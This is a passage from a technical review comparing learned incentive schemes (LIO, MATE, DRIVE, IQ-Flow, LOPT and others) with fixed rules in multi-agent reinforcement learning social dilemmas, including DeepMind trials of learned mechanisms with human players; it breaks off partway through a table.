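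LIO's success in four-agent Coin may mean less than it seems to, because LIO may have had little cooperation to lose. In a similar earlier experiment by Phan and colleagues, agents under LIO picked up coins of their own colour about 30 to 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they ignored colour.

MATE's failures are as relevant as LIO's to whether learned incentives need built-in structure. Replacing a learned incentive with a constant removes one source of error, but the designer must then choose the right constant, and it will no longer be right if the scale of the rewards changes.

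### How fair was the comparison?

The comparison comes from the paper that introduced DRIVE. It set LIO's cap from the original rewards, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in Coin and 0.25 in Harvest, and chose the shared training settings without any reward changes. That is a reasonable way to test how a method copes with unexpected changes. But a designer who expected rewards to grow could have set a cap of 15, allowing a sufficient incentive in the Prisoner's Dilemma under all four changes. The cap in Harvest looks low even with constant rewards. An apple is worth 1, so it would take incentives from more than four agents to outweigh the reward lost by leaving one on the tree.

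All the methods ran on the same basic policy-gradient learner, which makes the comparison cleaner. Yang and colleagues also trained LIO this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they used actor-critic agents for Cleanup, their hardest game. Altmann and colleagues didn't test Cleanup, where LIO had its best-known success.

The reward changes were also the kind that DRIVE's proofs cover. Each multiplied every agent's rewards by the same number and added at most 0.001. Altmann and colleagues leave other changes, such as rewards that hit a ceiling or depend on the state of the game, to future work. DRIVE would also have difficulty if the agents' rewards changed by different amounts. If one player measures its payoffs in units a tenth the size, mutual cooperation gives −10 to that player and −1 to the other, and the exchange transfers reward between them although nobody has defected. Phan and colleagues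 list the same limitation for MATE, which assumes that all agents share one currency. A LIO giver learns how the recipient responds instead of comparing rewards, so it can in principle discover what an incentive is worth to an agent with different units, as long as the cap is high enough.

### Would normalising rewards protect LIO?

Automatically rescaling rewards is an obvious remedy, and Altmann and colleagues already normalised returns for every method in the comparison, including LIO. At each epoch, an agent subtracted the mean of its returns and divided by their standard deviation. For an agent that receives no incentives, this exactly cancels any change in reward scale.

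Normalisation doesn't help LIO, because it happens after the payments are added. In the tripled game, a defector gains 3 and forgoes a payment of 2. Dividing both by σ leaves 3/σ and 2/σ, so defecting still yields more. Altmann and colleagues write in a short version of their paper that normalisation preserves the learning updates but not the ratio between incentives and rewards.

Normalising the extrinsic rewards before adding the payments would preserve that ratio. The tripled game would then have the same normalised rewards as the original, so a payment that worked before would still work. But the standard deviation is a poor unit for normalising because it depends on how the agents behave. When both players in the reference game act at random, the standard deviation of their payoffs is about 1.12, so the gain from defecting is 0.9 in normalised units. Once each player defects only 1%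 of the time, nearly every payoff is −1, the standard deviation falls to 0.22, and the same gain becomes 4.5. The payment needed to offset that gain would then exceed LIO's cap.

The difference between the best and worst recent payoffs would be steadier. It is 3 in the reference game and 9 in the tripled one, so the necessary payment would be one third of the difference in both, as long as agents still explore enough that each player sometimes exploits and is sometimes exploited. LIO could then use the same cap at any scale. Altmann and colleagues tested neither kind of reward normalisation, so their results show that LIO is fragile with a fixed cap but don't show that learned incentives must be fragile.

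### Other comparisons of peer incentives

Phan and colleagues' own comparison used constant rewards and also consisted of 20 runs. MATE matched LIO in the Prisoner's Dilemma and did better in both versions of Coin. In the two-agent version, one LIO agent usually collected most of the coins while rewarding the other for moving elsewhere. In Harvest, the methods did about equally well with six agents. With 12, LIO agents learned some restraint but then began to tag each other and overharvest, while MATE agents stayed cooperative. This evidence is stronger than usual for a comparison run by a method's designers, because Phan and colleagues chose the shared training settings to suit LIO and ordinary learning and then reused them for MATE.

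Several later methods keep MATE's exchange but adjust the token. Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, start each agent's token at 0.1 and update it once per epoch:

new token = old token + 0.1 × (relative change in estimated value) × |lowest reward seen so far|

If an agent's estimated value rises by half and its lowest reward has been −2, its token grows by 0.1. The agents then average their tokens using a form of secret sharing, which reveals the average but not any one agent's token. They should agree on a token because, in an earlier test in two-agent Coin, cooperation was highest when both agents used 1 or both used 2, and lower when one used 1 and the other 2.

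The main experiments used eight seeds. The table gives the share of coins that went to the agent of the same colour for Coin, and the total reward for Harvest. MEDIATE has two versions, and the table shows the better one for each game.

| Method | Coin, 2 agents, smaller rewards | Coin, 6 agents | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1,232 |
| Adjusted tokens without averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
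| MATE with a token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| No incentives | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

In the game with smaller rewards, the fixed token and the learned incentive function did equally badly, while a token that adapts to the rewards nearly solved the game. With six agents, most of the benefit came from averaging, which makes every agent use the same amount. Agents that each adjusted their own token did hardly better than agents without incentives, so requiring a common amount helped more here than letting each agent choose. The Harvest results are weak evidence about any of the methods, because agents without incentives earned more than those using MATE or LIO.

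*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), from a different research group, also identifies the hand-tuned token as MATE's main limitation. In its version, agents share signals of whether their situation is improving and penalise themselves for inequality. This version learned faster than MATE in a four-agent game and did better on several other measures. However, *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still uses MATE's original rule, with tokens that are fixed and identical for all agents.

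These comparisons don't establish a stable ranking. LIO beat inequity aversion in Yang and colleagues' experiments, MATE beat LIO in Phan and colleagues' experiments, and DRIVE and MEDIATE each beat MATE. In every case, the researchers who ran the comparison had designed the winning method.

### Fixed rules depend on truthful reports

DRIVE works only if agents report their rewards honestly, and in the reference game a defector can gain by withholding its reward. It then never receives a negative difference, so it keeps its payoff of 0 while the cooperator is left with −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange, but this game has no such benefits because the exchange transfers nothing between two cooperators.

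Lying in a reply can be worse. If both players cooperate and one claims an average of −11 instead of −1, the liar sends back a difference of −10. This lowers the other player's reward from −1 to −11 and raises the liar's from −1 to 9. The rule sets no limit on such a claim. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge false replies as a weakness.

Missing replies matter less in larger groups. One honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its own reward, so in a fully connected group the defector is still penalised even if everyone else stays silent. But a defector that never reports its reward cannot be penalised, however many honest neighbours it has. The proof that cooperation is dominant therefore applies to agents that can defect in the game but must follow the exchange rule. If agents can choose whether to take part in the exchange, the designer needs some way to enforce the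 rule.

MATE reveals less, since a token doesn't disclose the reward behind it. Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent breaks the rules by leaving the exchange, sending no tokens, or ignoring the replies to its tokens. In four-agent Coin, each of these reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than one without incentives. In 12-agent Harvest, where agents communicate only with those in view, none of them did harm. Lost messages also did more damage in Coin, where cooperation fell when 10% of messages failed, than in Harvest, where MATE tolerated a failure rate of 40%.

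There is a tradeoff between privacy and adaptability here. MATE keeps rewards private, so it can't be used to determine how large a token should be, whereas DRIVE gets the scale right by making agents disclose their rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out that inequity aversion and similar preferences all require an agent to know every other agent's rewards. LIO's givers also need to know the recipients' rewards.

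### Fixed rules assume a particular kind of dilemma

DRIVE's swap works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating raises the other player's payoff, which the cooperator then receives through the swap. In games that require players to take different roles, the same swap can remove the incentive to do useful work.

In the two-player Escape Room, under the idealised exchange, the agent at the door reports 10 and the agent at the lever replies with −1 − 10 = −11, which swaps their rewards. Pulling the lever now earns 10 and leaving earns −1. If the agent at the door had stayed at the start instead, it would report 0, receive a reply of −1, and still end up with −1. It has no reason to leave, and nobody earns the 10 unless it does. LIO's ordinary incentives for pulling the lever avoid this problem.

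This calculation assumes that the agent at the lever sends no report, as Altmann and colleagues assume for exploited players. They didn't test DRIVE in Escape Room or Cleanup, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. The agents have equal roles in all the games they did test. In Coin and Harvest, an agent that earns much more than its neighbours has usually taken something from them. In Cleanup, the agent that picks the apples also earns far more than the one that cleans, but the group needs both.

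Inequity aversion makes a similar assumption, and its designers note that the mix of weights in the population needs particular care in games with unequal outcomes. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies these games, which it says research on sequential social dilemmas has rarely covered. Agents in them have different actions or rewards, and some face a stronger temptation than others, so equal rewards may be neither achievable nor fair.

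A fixed rule also limits agents to schemes its designer thought of. LIO agents worked out their own division of labour in Cleanup, though with help from the cleaning-beam input. MATE's rule can reward a cleaner only indirectly, when a neighbour's situation happens to improve, and an idle neighbour beside the cleaner receives the same token. Phan and colleagues suggest having each agent learn the size of its tokens, as in LIO, but exchange them under MATE's rule. That would let agents with different currencies find suitable amounts, although the rule would still determine who gets a token and when.

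## Central planners that learn incentives

A central planner that pursues the group's total reward gains nothing by leaving others to do the rewarding and punishing, so the second-order dilemma doesn't arise. This makes the effect of built-in structure easier to see, but there is still a delay between giving an incentive and benefiting from it.

### Predicting the next learning step

The planner of Baumann and colleagues handles the delay by predicting how each player will learn. If θᵢ is player i's policy and Δθᵢ its predicted next step, the total reward V after that step is approximately

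V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV

where ∇ᵢV is the effect on total reward of a small change in player i's policy. Incentives enter only through Δθᵢ, so the planner increases the ones that push each player's step in a direction that helps the group. The calculation resembles LIO's, with total reward in place of the giver's return and a predicted step in place of a real one.

The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs of 4,000 episodes. Each player started out cooperating 25% of the time.

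| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner with exact values | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| 4,000 more episodes with the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The Stag Hunt result for redistribution has a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, which is what seven successful runs and three complete failures would produce. Baumann and colleagues think the restriction hurts there because redistribution can't make mutual defection less attractive. But in their Stag Hunt, where R is 3, S is 0, T is 2 and P is 1, moving slightly more than 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would still make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

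The planner may fail to find this scheme because a lone cooperator adds nothing to the total payoff, which is 2 whether one player cooperates or neither does. As one player's probability of cooperating rises, the expected total increases at a rate of only four times the other player's probability of cooperating, so the planner's gradient shrinks as cooperation becomes rare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each cooperator adds 2 to the total whatever the other player does.

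Estimating values from play hurt results more than restricting payments did in two of the three games. It also made the planner wasteful, raising average incentives per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.77 to 3.31. The planner with exact values also produced high cooperation among ten players, but that game too had only one move and a simple payoff rule.

### The Incentive Designer

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the Incentive Designer, a central-planner version of LIO built by two of LIO's designers. Its objective is total reward. Because it uses LIO's method, it also needs the agents' policy parameters and gradients, or models fitted to their behaviour.

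The incentive function has more built-in structure than LIO's. In Escape Room, it outputs one incentive for each of the three possible moves, which goes to any agent that makes that move, so the network doesn't need more outputs when more agents join. In Cleanup, the three outputs are incentives for firing the cleaning beam, collecting apples and doing anything else, and the function also receives the vector that marks who fired the beam. Incentives lie between 0 and 2 because the designers knew that slightly more than 1 offsets the penalty for pulling the lever.

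Yang and colleagues ran Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, and with ten agents, five of whom must. The highest possible total rewards are 3 × 10 − 2 = 28 and 5 × 10 − 5 = 45. The Incentive Designer came close to both. Its published scores are lower, about 26 and 40, because they subtract the incentives it gave. In a two-agent version, the agent at the lever received an incentive of just over 1 through most of training, and incentives to the other agent fell to zero.

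A planner that learned incentives as ordinary actions failed in Escape Room, except in one of its eight runs with discrete payments, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. Because this planner also served the whole group, its failure is strong evidence that removing free-riding isn't enough. It also failed in Cleanup, where the Incentive Designer got one agent to clean while the other picked apples. Baumann and colleagues' earlier planner learned more slowly in two-agent Escape Room and became numerically unstable.

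The Incentive Designer also outperformed the ordinary planner in a simulated economy, but by a smaller margin than in the other two games. Agents in this economy gather resources, trade and build houses, while the planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and tries to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The economy isn't known to be a social dilemma. Yang and colleagues explain that agents earn something at any tax rate, so even an ordinary planner always gets feedback to learn from. In Escape Room, by contrast, a payment below 1 produces no visible benefit.

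Looking only a short way ahead also caused a problem in the economy. In one run that began with agents already trained without taxes, the Incentive Designer quickly raised its score by taxing high earners heavily, which made incomes almost equal. Agents then worked less and productivity collapsed. The planner later lowered those taxes and recovered, but freezing it at the early peak would have kept a harmful policy in place.

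### IQ-Flow puts the structure in the training target

Incentive Q-Flow (IQ-Flow), by Guresti and colleagues, checks whether an agent that maximised only its own reward would choose the action that is best for the group, and changes the incentives where it wouldn't. It does this without tracking how the agents learn.

The planner stores the agents' observations, actions and rewards. From these records it learns three values for each action an agent could take, with the other agents' current actions held fixed:

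- the future reward of the whole group
- the agent's own future reward, including incentives
- the agent's own future reward without incentives.

These values have to describe policies that agents may not be following yet, such as full cooperation. IQ-Flow estimates them with implicit Q-learning, which learns from stored data and favours the best outcomes in it by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. With a weighting of 0.9, for example, an outcome above the current estimate shifts it nine times as much as an outcome equally far below. This avoids guessing the value of actions that never occurred, but the stored data must contain some cooperation.

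Call the group's best action a_coop and the agent's own best action, with incentives, a_self. The main training loss is

−log(softmax probability of a_coop) if a_coop ≠ a_self, and 0 otherwise.

The softmax turns the agent's own values, including incentives, into probabilities. In a single round of the reference game against a cooperator, the group gets −2 if the agent cooperates and −3 if it defects, so the best action for the group, a_coop, is to cooperate. The agent itself gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so its own best action, a_self, is to defect. Without an incentive, the softmax gives cooperation a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. An incentive of 0.5 for cooperating raises the probability to 38% and lowers the loss to 0.97. Once the incentive exceeds 1, the two best actions agree and the loss disappears. In the idealised proof for LIO, by contrast, the gap between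 incentives keeps growing after cooperation is complete.

IQ-Flow also uses a meta-gradient, but it differentiates through its own learning instead of the agents'. It simulates 20 updates to its estimate of an agent's incentivised value on one batch of records, calculates the loss on another batch, and computes how different incentives would have changed that loss. It therefore doesn't need access to the agents' policies or learning rules, but it requires every agent's rewards, which agents with competing interests might not want to disclose.

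IQ-Flow's incentive function is a neural network that receives the combined observations and the full set of actions, with no cleaning-beam vector. The built-in structure is in the target, which counts an incentive as successful if it makes the group's best action the selfish choice. IQ-Flow also bounds the incentives and adds two penalties. One applies where the agent would have cooperated without incentives, and the other applies everywhere else, to prevent large incentives early in training. IQ-Flow could learn without these penalties, but in Cleanup it did best with both.

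The target misses some failures to cooperate because it evaluates one agent at a time. Suppose three agents play a single step of Escape Room and two must pull the lever. If the other two stay at the start, the third only loses 1 by going to the lever, so staying is best for both that agent and the group. The loss is therefore zero, even though the group could have earned 8. Longer episodes reduce the problem, because the value of going to the lever can include the chance that another agent follows.

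### How IQ-Flow compared with the Incentive Designer

In repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, IQ-Flow changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice whichever move the other player made. It did this without the two charges or any tuning of its settings.

In five-agent Escape Room, IQ-Flow and the Incentive Designer both reached 28, but IQ-Flow got there faster. With ten agents, IQ-Flow reached 45, while the Incentive Designer did about as badly as agents without incentives. Guresti and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the Incentive Designer's published success. They used the published learning rates and network sizes, so either the method is sensitive to other details or the two implementations differ in some important way. Both planners also had unusually informative data in this game, because the agents' exploration rate never fell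 below 50%.

In Cleanup, two agents played on the 7-by-7 map. IQ-Flow matched the return of agents trained on shared reward, the reference for the best achievable return, and the Incentive Designer came close. The Incentive Designer rewarded both the cleaner and the harvester, although the harvester needed no incentive to pick apples. IQ-Flow gave the cleaner about the same reward but gave the harvester nothing extra.

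Guresti and colleagues attribute the difference to IQ-Flow's ability to detect where a dilemma exists, but the charges may also explain part of it. The Incentive Designer's charge had a weight of only 0.0001, which does little to discourage a useless payment, while IQ-Flow's charge for paying agents that would cooperate anyway had a weight of 0.25. The weights differ between games, so a designer still has to tune them.

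In this comparison, Guresti and colleagues also removed some structure from the Incentive Designer by giving its incentive function the full set of actions instead of the cleaning-beam vector. It still came close to the best return, so a planner may depend less on the cleaning-beam vector than LIO does. The evidence is indirect, because the new version also used different code and settings, and nobody compared the two inputs directly.

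The resets every 1,000 episodes that stabilised IQ-Flow late in training also affect its published results. Guresti and colleagues measured performance only every 500 episodes, to leave out the temporary losses while new agents were learning, so the published curve shows how well agents do after some time under the incentives but omits the reward the group loses after each reset.

### New agents under fixed incentives

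In the most important experiment, new agents started from scratch in two-player Cleanup with a trained IQ-Flow planner that was kept frozen. They learned much faster than agents trained on shared reward and reached a higher return. Incentives tied to an agent's own actions can provide a clearer signal than shared reward.

LIO was unreliable when frozen, so this result suggests that structure in the objective can substitute for structure in the function. LIO's objective depends only on the giver's current partner, which probably explains why its function stopped treating missed shots correctly. IQ-Flow's objective requires the selfish choice to be right in every situation in its records, including those from much earlier in training.

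But the two methods also learned from different experience. IQ-Flow reused old records, and resets kept giving it inexperienced agents to learn from. Comparing frozen IQ-Flow planners trained with and without resets would show how much the resets contribute. Giving the Incentive Designer the same resets would then help isolate the effect of the objective.

A two-player map also doesn't test the hardest part of larger groups, which is dividing up the roles. With two agents, one cleans and the other harvests, but with ten, several could clean, and each additional cleaner adds less value. If nobody is cleaning, IQ-Flow's target might identify cleaning as the best action for every agent near the river, and the planner could reward too many of them for doing it. Ten-agent Escape Room required a similar division of roles, but Guresti and colleagues reported no frozen test there. The new agents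 in Cleanup were also the same kind of learner on the same map, so the result provides little evidence about changes in reward scale, group size or learning method.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) reports a second success. Its planner recommends an action to each of two agents in the game Coin, and can add to their rewards but not subtract from them. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other agent's colour. Taking the other agent's coin doesn't directly penalise that agent, but it earns the group 0.8 less than if that agent had collected it.

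The training objective again contains much of the structure. It requires the planner to make following the recommendation an agent's best choice whatever the other agent does, with the smallest possible payments. The two agents shared one network during training. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents with separate networks under the learned planner. Total reward stayed close to the optimum, with payments equal to just over 30% of it, and the agents followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states.

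They also tested a fixed rule that distributed a constant share of the group's reward. With the same budget, it produced a much lower total reward because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. The learned scheme clearly beat a simple formula here, unlike in the comparisons between LIO and fixed exchange rules, but the result involves only two agents. On a smaller grid, the planner also needed small extra payments to keep agents from deviating.

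### Building in a tax formula

Designers can also leave the objective simple and restrict the payments to a tax formula. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, do this in a method whose name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. Their planner changes the reward of agent i by

−θᵢ rᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼ rⱼ

where rᵢ is the agent's reward, θᵢ its tax rate and δᵢ its share of the revenue. A neural network chooses the rates and shares from the state, all the agents' actions and their rewards. The planner can also save revenue in a bank. This is useful in Cleanup, where an agent may need payment for cleaning before anyone has picked an apple to tax. A penalty during training encourages taxes and allowances to balance.

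In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Baumann and colleagues, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If the planner taxes a lone defector at 50% and gives the revenue to the cooperator, both end up with 2. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. The same tax rate works if all payoffs are ten times larger. The formula could therefore make a learned planner less sensitive than LIO to changes in reward scale, although Hua and colleagues didn't test this.

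Two theorems support the method, but neither accounts for how agents influence one another, which is central to a social dilemma. The first theorem is that suitable tax and allowance rates always exist. Its proof calculates the tax rate by dividing the harm an agent causes by the agent's own reward, so the rate can exceed 100%. In the original version of Coin, for example, picking up another player's coin earns a reward of 1 and reduces the other player's reward by 2, so the tax would be 200%, but the planner's network can't output a rate above 100%.

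LOPT reached the best total reward in Escape Room with two and three agents. In two-player Cleanup, Hua and colleagues restored the turning actions that LIO's designers had removed. LOPT came close to the best return on both maps, while LIO failed to learn an efficient policy. LIO was run with settings from earlier work, so poor tuning for the harder game may have contributed to its failure.

LOPT also beat three baselines in five-player Cleanup on an 18-by-25 map, with episodes of 1,000 steps. In a recorded episode, one agent cleaned full time, two harvested full time, and two did both. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner large allowances. This is a much larger test than IQ-Flow's, which had two players, but the agents and planner were still learning together, and Hua and colleagues report no test in which new agents learned under a frozen planner.

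LOPT's planner used ordinary reinforcement learning, which had failed for Yang and colleagues' baseline planner. The tax formula may have made the problem easier by linking incentives to rewards the agents had earned. But LOPT also had a bank, a balance penalty and, in Escape Room, a learning rate ten times LIO's. The formula's contribution remains uncertain without a version of LOPT that keeps these features but replaces the formula with unrestricted payments.

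### Planning for agents that respond differently

A planner can also fail because the agents it gives incentives to have different preferences from those in training. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training the planner against agents that learn to lower its score. Whenever an agent gives up more than a set amount of its own reward to do so, the method increases the weight on that agent's own reward. The planner then has to perform well even when agents settle on behaviour that is plausible but bad for the planner.

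They tested this approach in a version of the simulated economy described above. The table shows productivity multiplied by equality for five tax policies. The Saez formula comes from economic theory and adjusts tax rates as the economy changes.

| Tax policy | Taxpayers as in training | Less risk-averse | More risk-averse | Noisier choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 326 | 527 | 162 | 112 |
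| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 150 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 189 | 127 |
| Learned with ordinary training | 386 | 628 | 123 | 129 |
| Learned against unfavourable responses | 375 | 646 | 164 | 131 |

The ordinary learned policy performed best with familiar taxpayers but worst with more risk-averse ones, where even having no tax did better. Training against unfavourable responses recovered much of that loss but slightly reduced performance with familiar taxpayers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats the fixed policies throughout, but the Saez formula did clearly better with the more risk-averse taxpayers. A good formula can therefore be more robust than a learned policy, even one trained for robustness.

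In the worst case, a planner needs some prior knowledge of how agents respond to incentives. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that meets agents of unknown types one at a time, in an order chosen to make its task as hard as possible. The paper proves that without prior knowledge of the agents' behaviour, the planner's total loss compared with the best fixed incentive can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case its average loss per round never shrinks.

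Learning becomes possible if the planner knows which action each type would choose under any incentive, or if responses change smoothly as incentives change. Unlike the convergence theorems, this result shows that some structure is necessary, but that structure can be assumptions about the recipients rather than restrictions on the incentive function. The result has little bearing on a planner that meets the same agents repeatedly and can watch them learn.

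Recent planners obtain this knowledge in different ways. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to infer agents' hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, from their behaviour. The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) instead assumes that the game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It sets new incentives each season after observing noisy records of previous seasons, and it assumes that the agents play an equilibrium within each season. This equilibrium assumption is much stronger than what IQ-Flow assumes about agents, since IQ-Flow can learn from the records of agents that are still far from equilibrium.

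## Trials of learned schemes with human players

Nobody knows the exact rule by which people learn, so a planner for human players can't calculate their next update as LIO does for its recipients and must rely on records of how people have behaved. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained planners on such records for two games that people played for real money. In both games they froze the planner before new players encountered it, so these trials are a hard test of whether a learned scheme transfers.

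### A scheme that people vote for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, every player gets some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a planner divides it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, each coin contributed returns only 0.4 of a coin to the player who gave it, so the game is a social dilemma.

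One player gets 10 coins every round. The other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. The learned scheme competed against three fixed rules:

- Equal shares, under which contributions declined.
- Proportional shares, which return 1.6 coins for every coin a player contributes. This removes the dilemma but preserves the inequality.
- Relative shares, which depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute, so giving 4 out of 4 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

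Relative shares can discourage the richest player from contributing. If one player has 10 coins, the others have 4 each, and everyone contributes everything, each player gets 8.8 back. The richest player would have kept 10 by contributing nothing. In an early experiment, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richest player's contributions didn't rise.

To train the planner, Koster and colleagues first built virtual players. These were neural networks with a memory of earlier rounds, fitted to pilot data from about 4,000 people to predict a player's next contribution. The virtual players also voted between schemes. If d is the difference in a player's total payout under schemes A and B, measured relative to the coins the player started each round with, then

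probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

A difference of 1 therefore gives an 80% chance of a vote for A. The planner learned to win as many of these votes as possible against the "relative shares" rule, which was the strongest of the fixed rules in a simulated tournament.

New players then played ten rounds with the frozen planner and ten with a rival, and voted on which to play with again. The main experiments had 4,776 participants, and another 244 took part in a comparison of the planner with human referees.

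| Rival | Share of votes for the learned scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66% |
| Proportional shares | 61% |
| Relative shares | 55% |
| Planner trained with self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 62% |

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports that the learned scheme lost to relative shares when the poorer players had 2 coins each, with 162 of 372 votes (44%). It got 65% of the votes when all players had 10 coins. Predictions from the virtual players were 51% and 52%, which understated how much the result would depend on inequality.

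The winning scheme resembled relative shares but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, adds that the scheme overcompensated contributions when endowments were equal, presumably to help players discover sooner that contributing is profitable. The players received no explanation of the scheme and had to learn it from experience.

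The comparison with self-interested simulated players shows that training data mattered even though both planners had the same built-in structure. The planners differed only in their training: one trained with imitations of people, and the other with players that adjusted their contributions to raise their own reward. With unequal endowments, the second planner paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. With equal endowments, the two planners did about equally well.

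### What the designers built into the voting planner

The planner was a graph network, which applies the same calculations to every player, so if two players swap places, their payouts swap too. The planner can respond to what players have and contribute, but it can't learn to disadvantage whoever is player 2.

The learned scheme outputs four positive shares that add up to 1, so it always pays out the whole fund and can't take coins that a player has kept. It also has no memory, so it can't punish someone for an earlier round. Koster and colleagues left memory out to make the scheme easier to explain and to protect players' privacy. The human referees could remember earlier rounds and still lost the vote, though they had practised for only about an hour.

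The designers also gave the planner each player's contribution divided by that player's endowment as an input. Relative shares use this same ratio, so the input supplied an important part of the solution, much as the cleaning-beam input did for LIO. The planner's designers report no version without the symmetry, the balanced payouts or this ratio.

A later paper, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), provides a partial check. It gave the planner only endowments and contributions, without the ratio. It also removed two other pieces of prior knowledge, the hand-chosen rival and the fixed voting formula. Instead, the planner competed against a copy of itself, and a simple model learned players' preferences from real votes. Because both copies followed the same policy, any difference between the two games came from chance variation in how people played.

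Balaguer and colleagues repeated this process seven times with 1,656 participants in total, each time collecting new games, refitting the virtual players and improving the planner. Repeating the process helps with a circular problem that Tacchetti and colleagues describe. Training a good planner requires a model of how people respond to it, but researchers can't observe those responses until the planner exists.

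New participants preferred the resulting scheme to a strong existing one, so the ready-made ratio doesn't seem essential, although the training method also changed. The experiment kept the graph network and the balanced payouts, so it didn't test whether a planner could work without them.

### Sustaining a common pool

The second game is closer to the fishery problem. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave four players a shared pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner offers every player part of the pool, and the players decide how much to keep and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and it can't recover once it is empty. If the planner hands out the whole pool, players must return 1/1.4, or about 71%, to sustain it. Each player can earn more in the short run by returning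 less.

Koster and colleagues fitted virtual players to 537 games with real people. They then trained a planner to maximise the total that these virtual players kept over 40 rounds, rather than to win the group's votes. In the first experiment, 160 new groups played, 40 under the frozen planner and 40 under each of three fixed rules.

| Scheme | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Players still active at the end |
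|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 5% | All four |
| Half equal, half proportional to the last return | 30% | All four |
| Proportional to the last return | 60% | Never all four |
| Learned planner | 65% | All four in more than half of these games |

The planner also raised total earnings by about 150% over proportional offers, the best fixed rule on this measure, and distributed them more equally. Under proportional offers, a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and stay excluded. The learned planner usually excluded such players for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

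The planner was also more forgiving when the pool was full. The 2024 preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* describes a simulation that tested this by giving the planner false figures for the pool. The planner behaved much like the proportional rule when the figure was 90% too low, and its offers became more equal when the figure was too high.

The results also held as players gained experience. In a later experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either a retrained planner or proportional offers. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional offers, even though the instructions for proportional offers explained how much players could keep without shrinking the pool.

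### Was the graph network necessary?

This planner also used a graph network, which guaranteed equal offers in the first round and the same treatment for players in identical situations. Unlike the voting planner, it had a memory. It took in the previous offers and returns and the size of the pool, then divided the pool into five shares, one for each player and one to leave in the pool, so it could never offer more than the pool contained.

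Koster and colleagues tested a version without memory on another 40 groups. It was only slightly less effective, so memory helped but was not essential.

They also write that a graph network was "crucial" for a strong planner, which is the closest any report of these trials comes to a claim that a learned scheme needs built-in structure. Their evidence is early prototypes without a graph network, but they hadn't tuned those prototypes and had trained them when only 303 of the 537 games were available. They publish no side-by-side results. Without the graph network, a planner would have to learn from examples to treat players alike, and better tuning or more data might have been enough for that.

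A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same virtual players and tune them with equal effort. This would take little computing, because each published experiment ran on a single graphics processor within 24 hours. The virtual players also closely predicted the human results in this game, so a simulation could show which comparisons were worth repeating with people.

### Turning the learned scheme into a simple rule

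After studying how the planner behaved, Koster and colleagues wrote a rule that imitates it. If the pool contains R units, player i is offered

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's share of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²²

The weight w determines how much of the pool the rule divides equally. The exponent was set to 22 because that value produced the highest earnings of the many tried on the virtual players. With such a large exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

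| Size of the pool | Part divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
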